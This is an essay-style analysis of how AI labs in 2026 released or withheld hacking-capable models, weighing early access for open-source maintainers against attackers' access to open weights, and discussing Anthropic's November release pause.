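Maintainers already had plenty of flaw reports before Mythos was announced. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, as saying at the time that he spent hours a day on them and that many were really good. In May, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write fixes.

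Access to the model could have helped them with that work, since many of Glasswing's partners used Mythos to write fixes and to check new code before releasing it. But in June Anthropic still listed maintainers of critical open-source software among those it hoped to admit in later expansions. It had admitted about 200 organisations, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

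Admitting thousands of volunteers would have increased the chance that somebody lent or sold their access. But Anthropic could have closed any such account, and none of the volunteers would have held the weights. Anthropic could also have let each maintainer use Mythos only on their own project's code. I think the programme was too slow for the volunteers who maintain software that everyone depends on.

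Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an answer to this complaint. Baptista and Chen (2026) report that the company wanted open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced defensive tools, and that it began an "Open Source Shield" programme to check selected projects. Axios adds that maintainers could have a GLM model scan their code, and that Z.ai said its models had already found over 2,400 flaws, some in the Linux kernel.

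Publishing the weights gave every maintainer access at once, without an application, but it gave attackers access on the same day. Clem Delangue, the head of the AI platform Hugging Face, thinks this is a good trade. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test, and he says a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls that claim overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

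Hugging Face employs many AI engineers, so its success is weak evidence of how a water company with two computer technicians would fare. The order in which people get access matters a good deal for organisations like the water company. A maintainer who gets the model three months before attackers do can repair the software the company uses, and the technicians then only have to install the update.

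### The pause in November

By August the leading companies were holding back more of their work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was making heavy use of a stronger, unnamed model for coding and other internal work, and had no plan to release it. OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities.

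On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is to last until the company has better systems for flagging harmful use, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). It has no fixed end date and doesn't affect models that were already available to the public.

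In the delay model, Anthropic has made *G* longer. That protects people from misuse of its next model, including by anyone who would have found a way around the safeguards. But it doesn't change *R*. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he called a separate six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run "very substantial" in that race, as Lotz (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If a competitor releases an equal model in three months, a longer pause by Anthropic alone adds nothing to the delay, though it may still set an example.

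In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) counts on a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's responsible practices because employees and customers prefer them. He also wants laws that would bind every frontier developer. Developers who publish their model weights may be the hardest to bring under such laws. The Next Web reports that a new voluntary White House scheme reviews certain closed models for hacking risks but apparently doesn't cover open ones.

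A pause on release also still lets the company use the model internally. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. After that, the company could use the model to extend its lead while nobody outside could use it for defence. To get the benefit of the delay, it would have to keep giving outside defenders access while the public waited.
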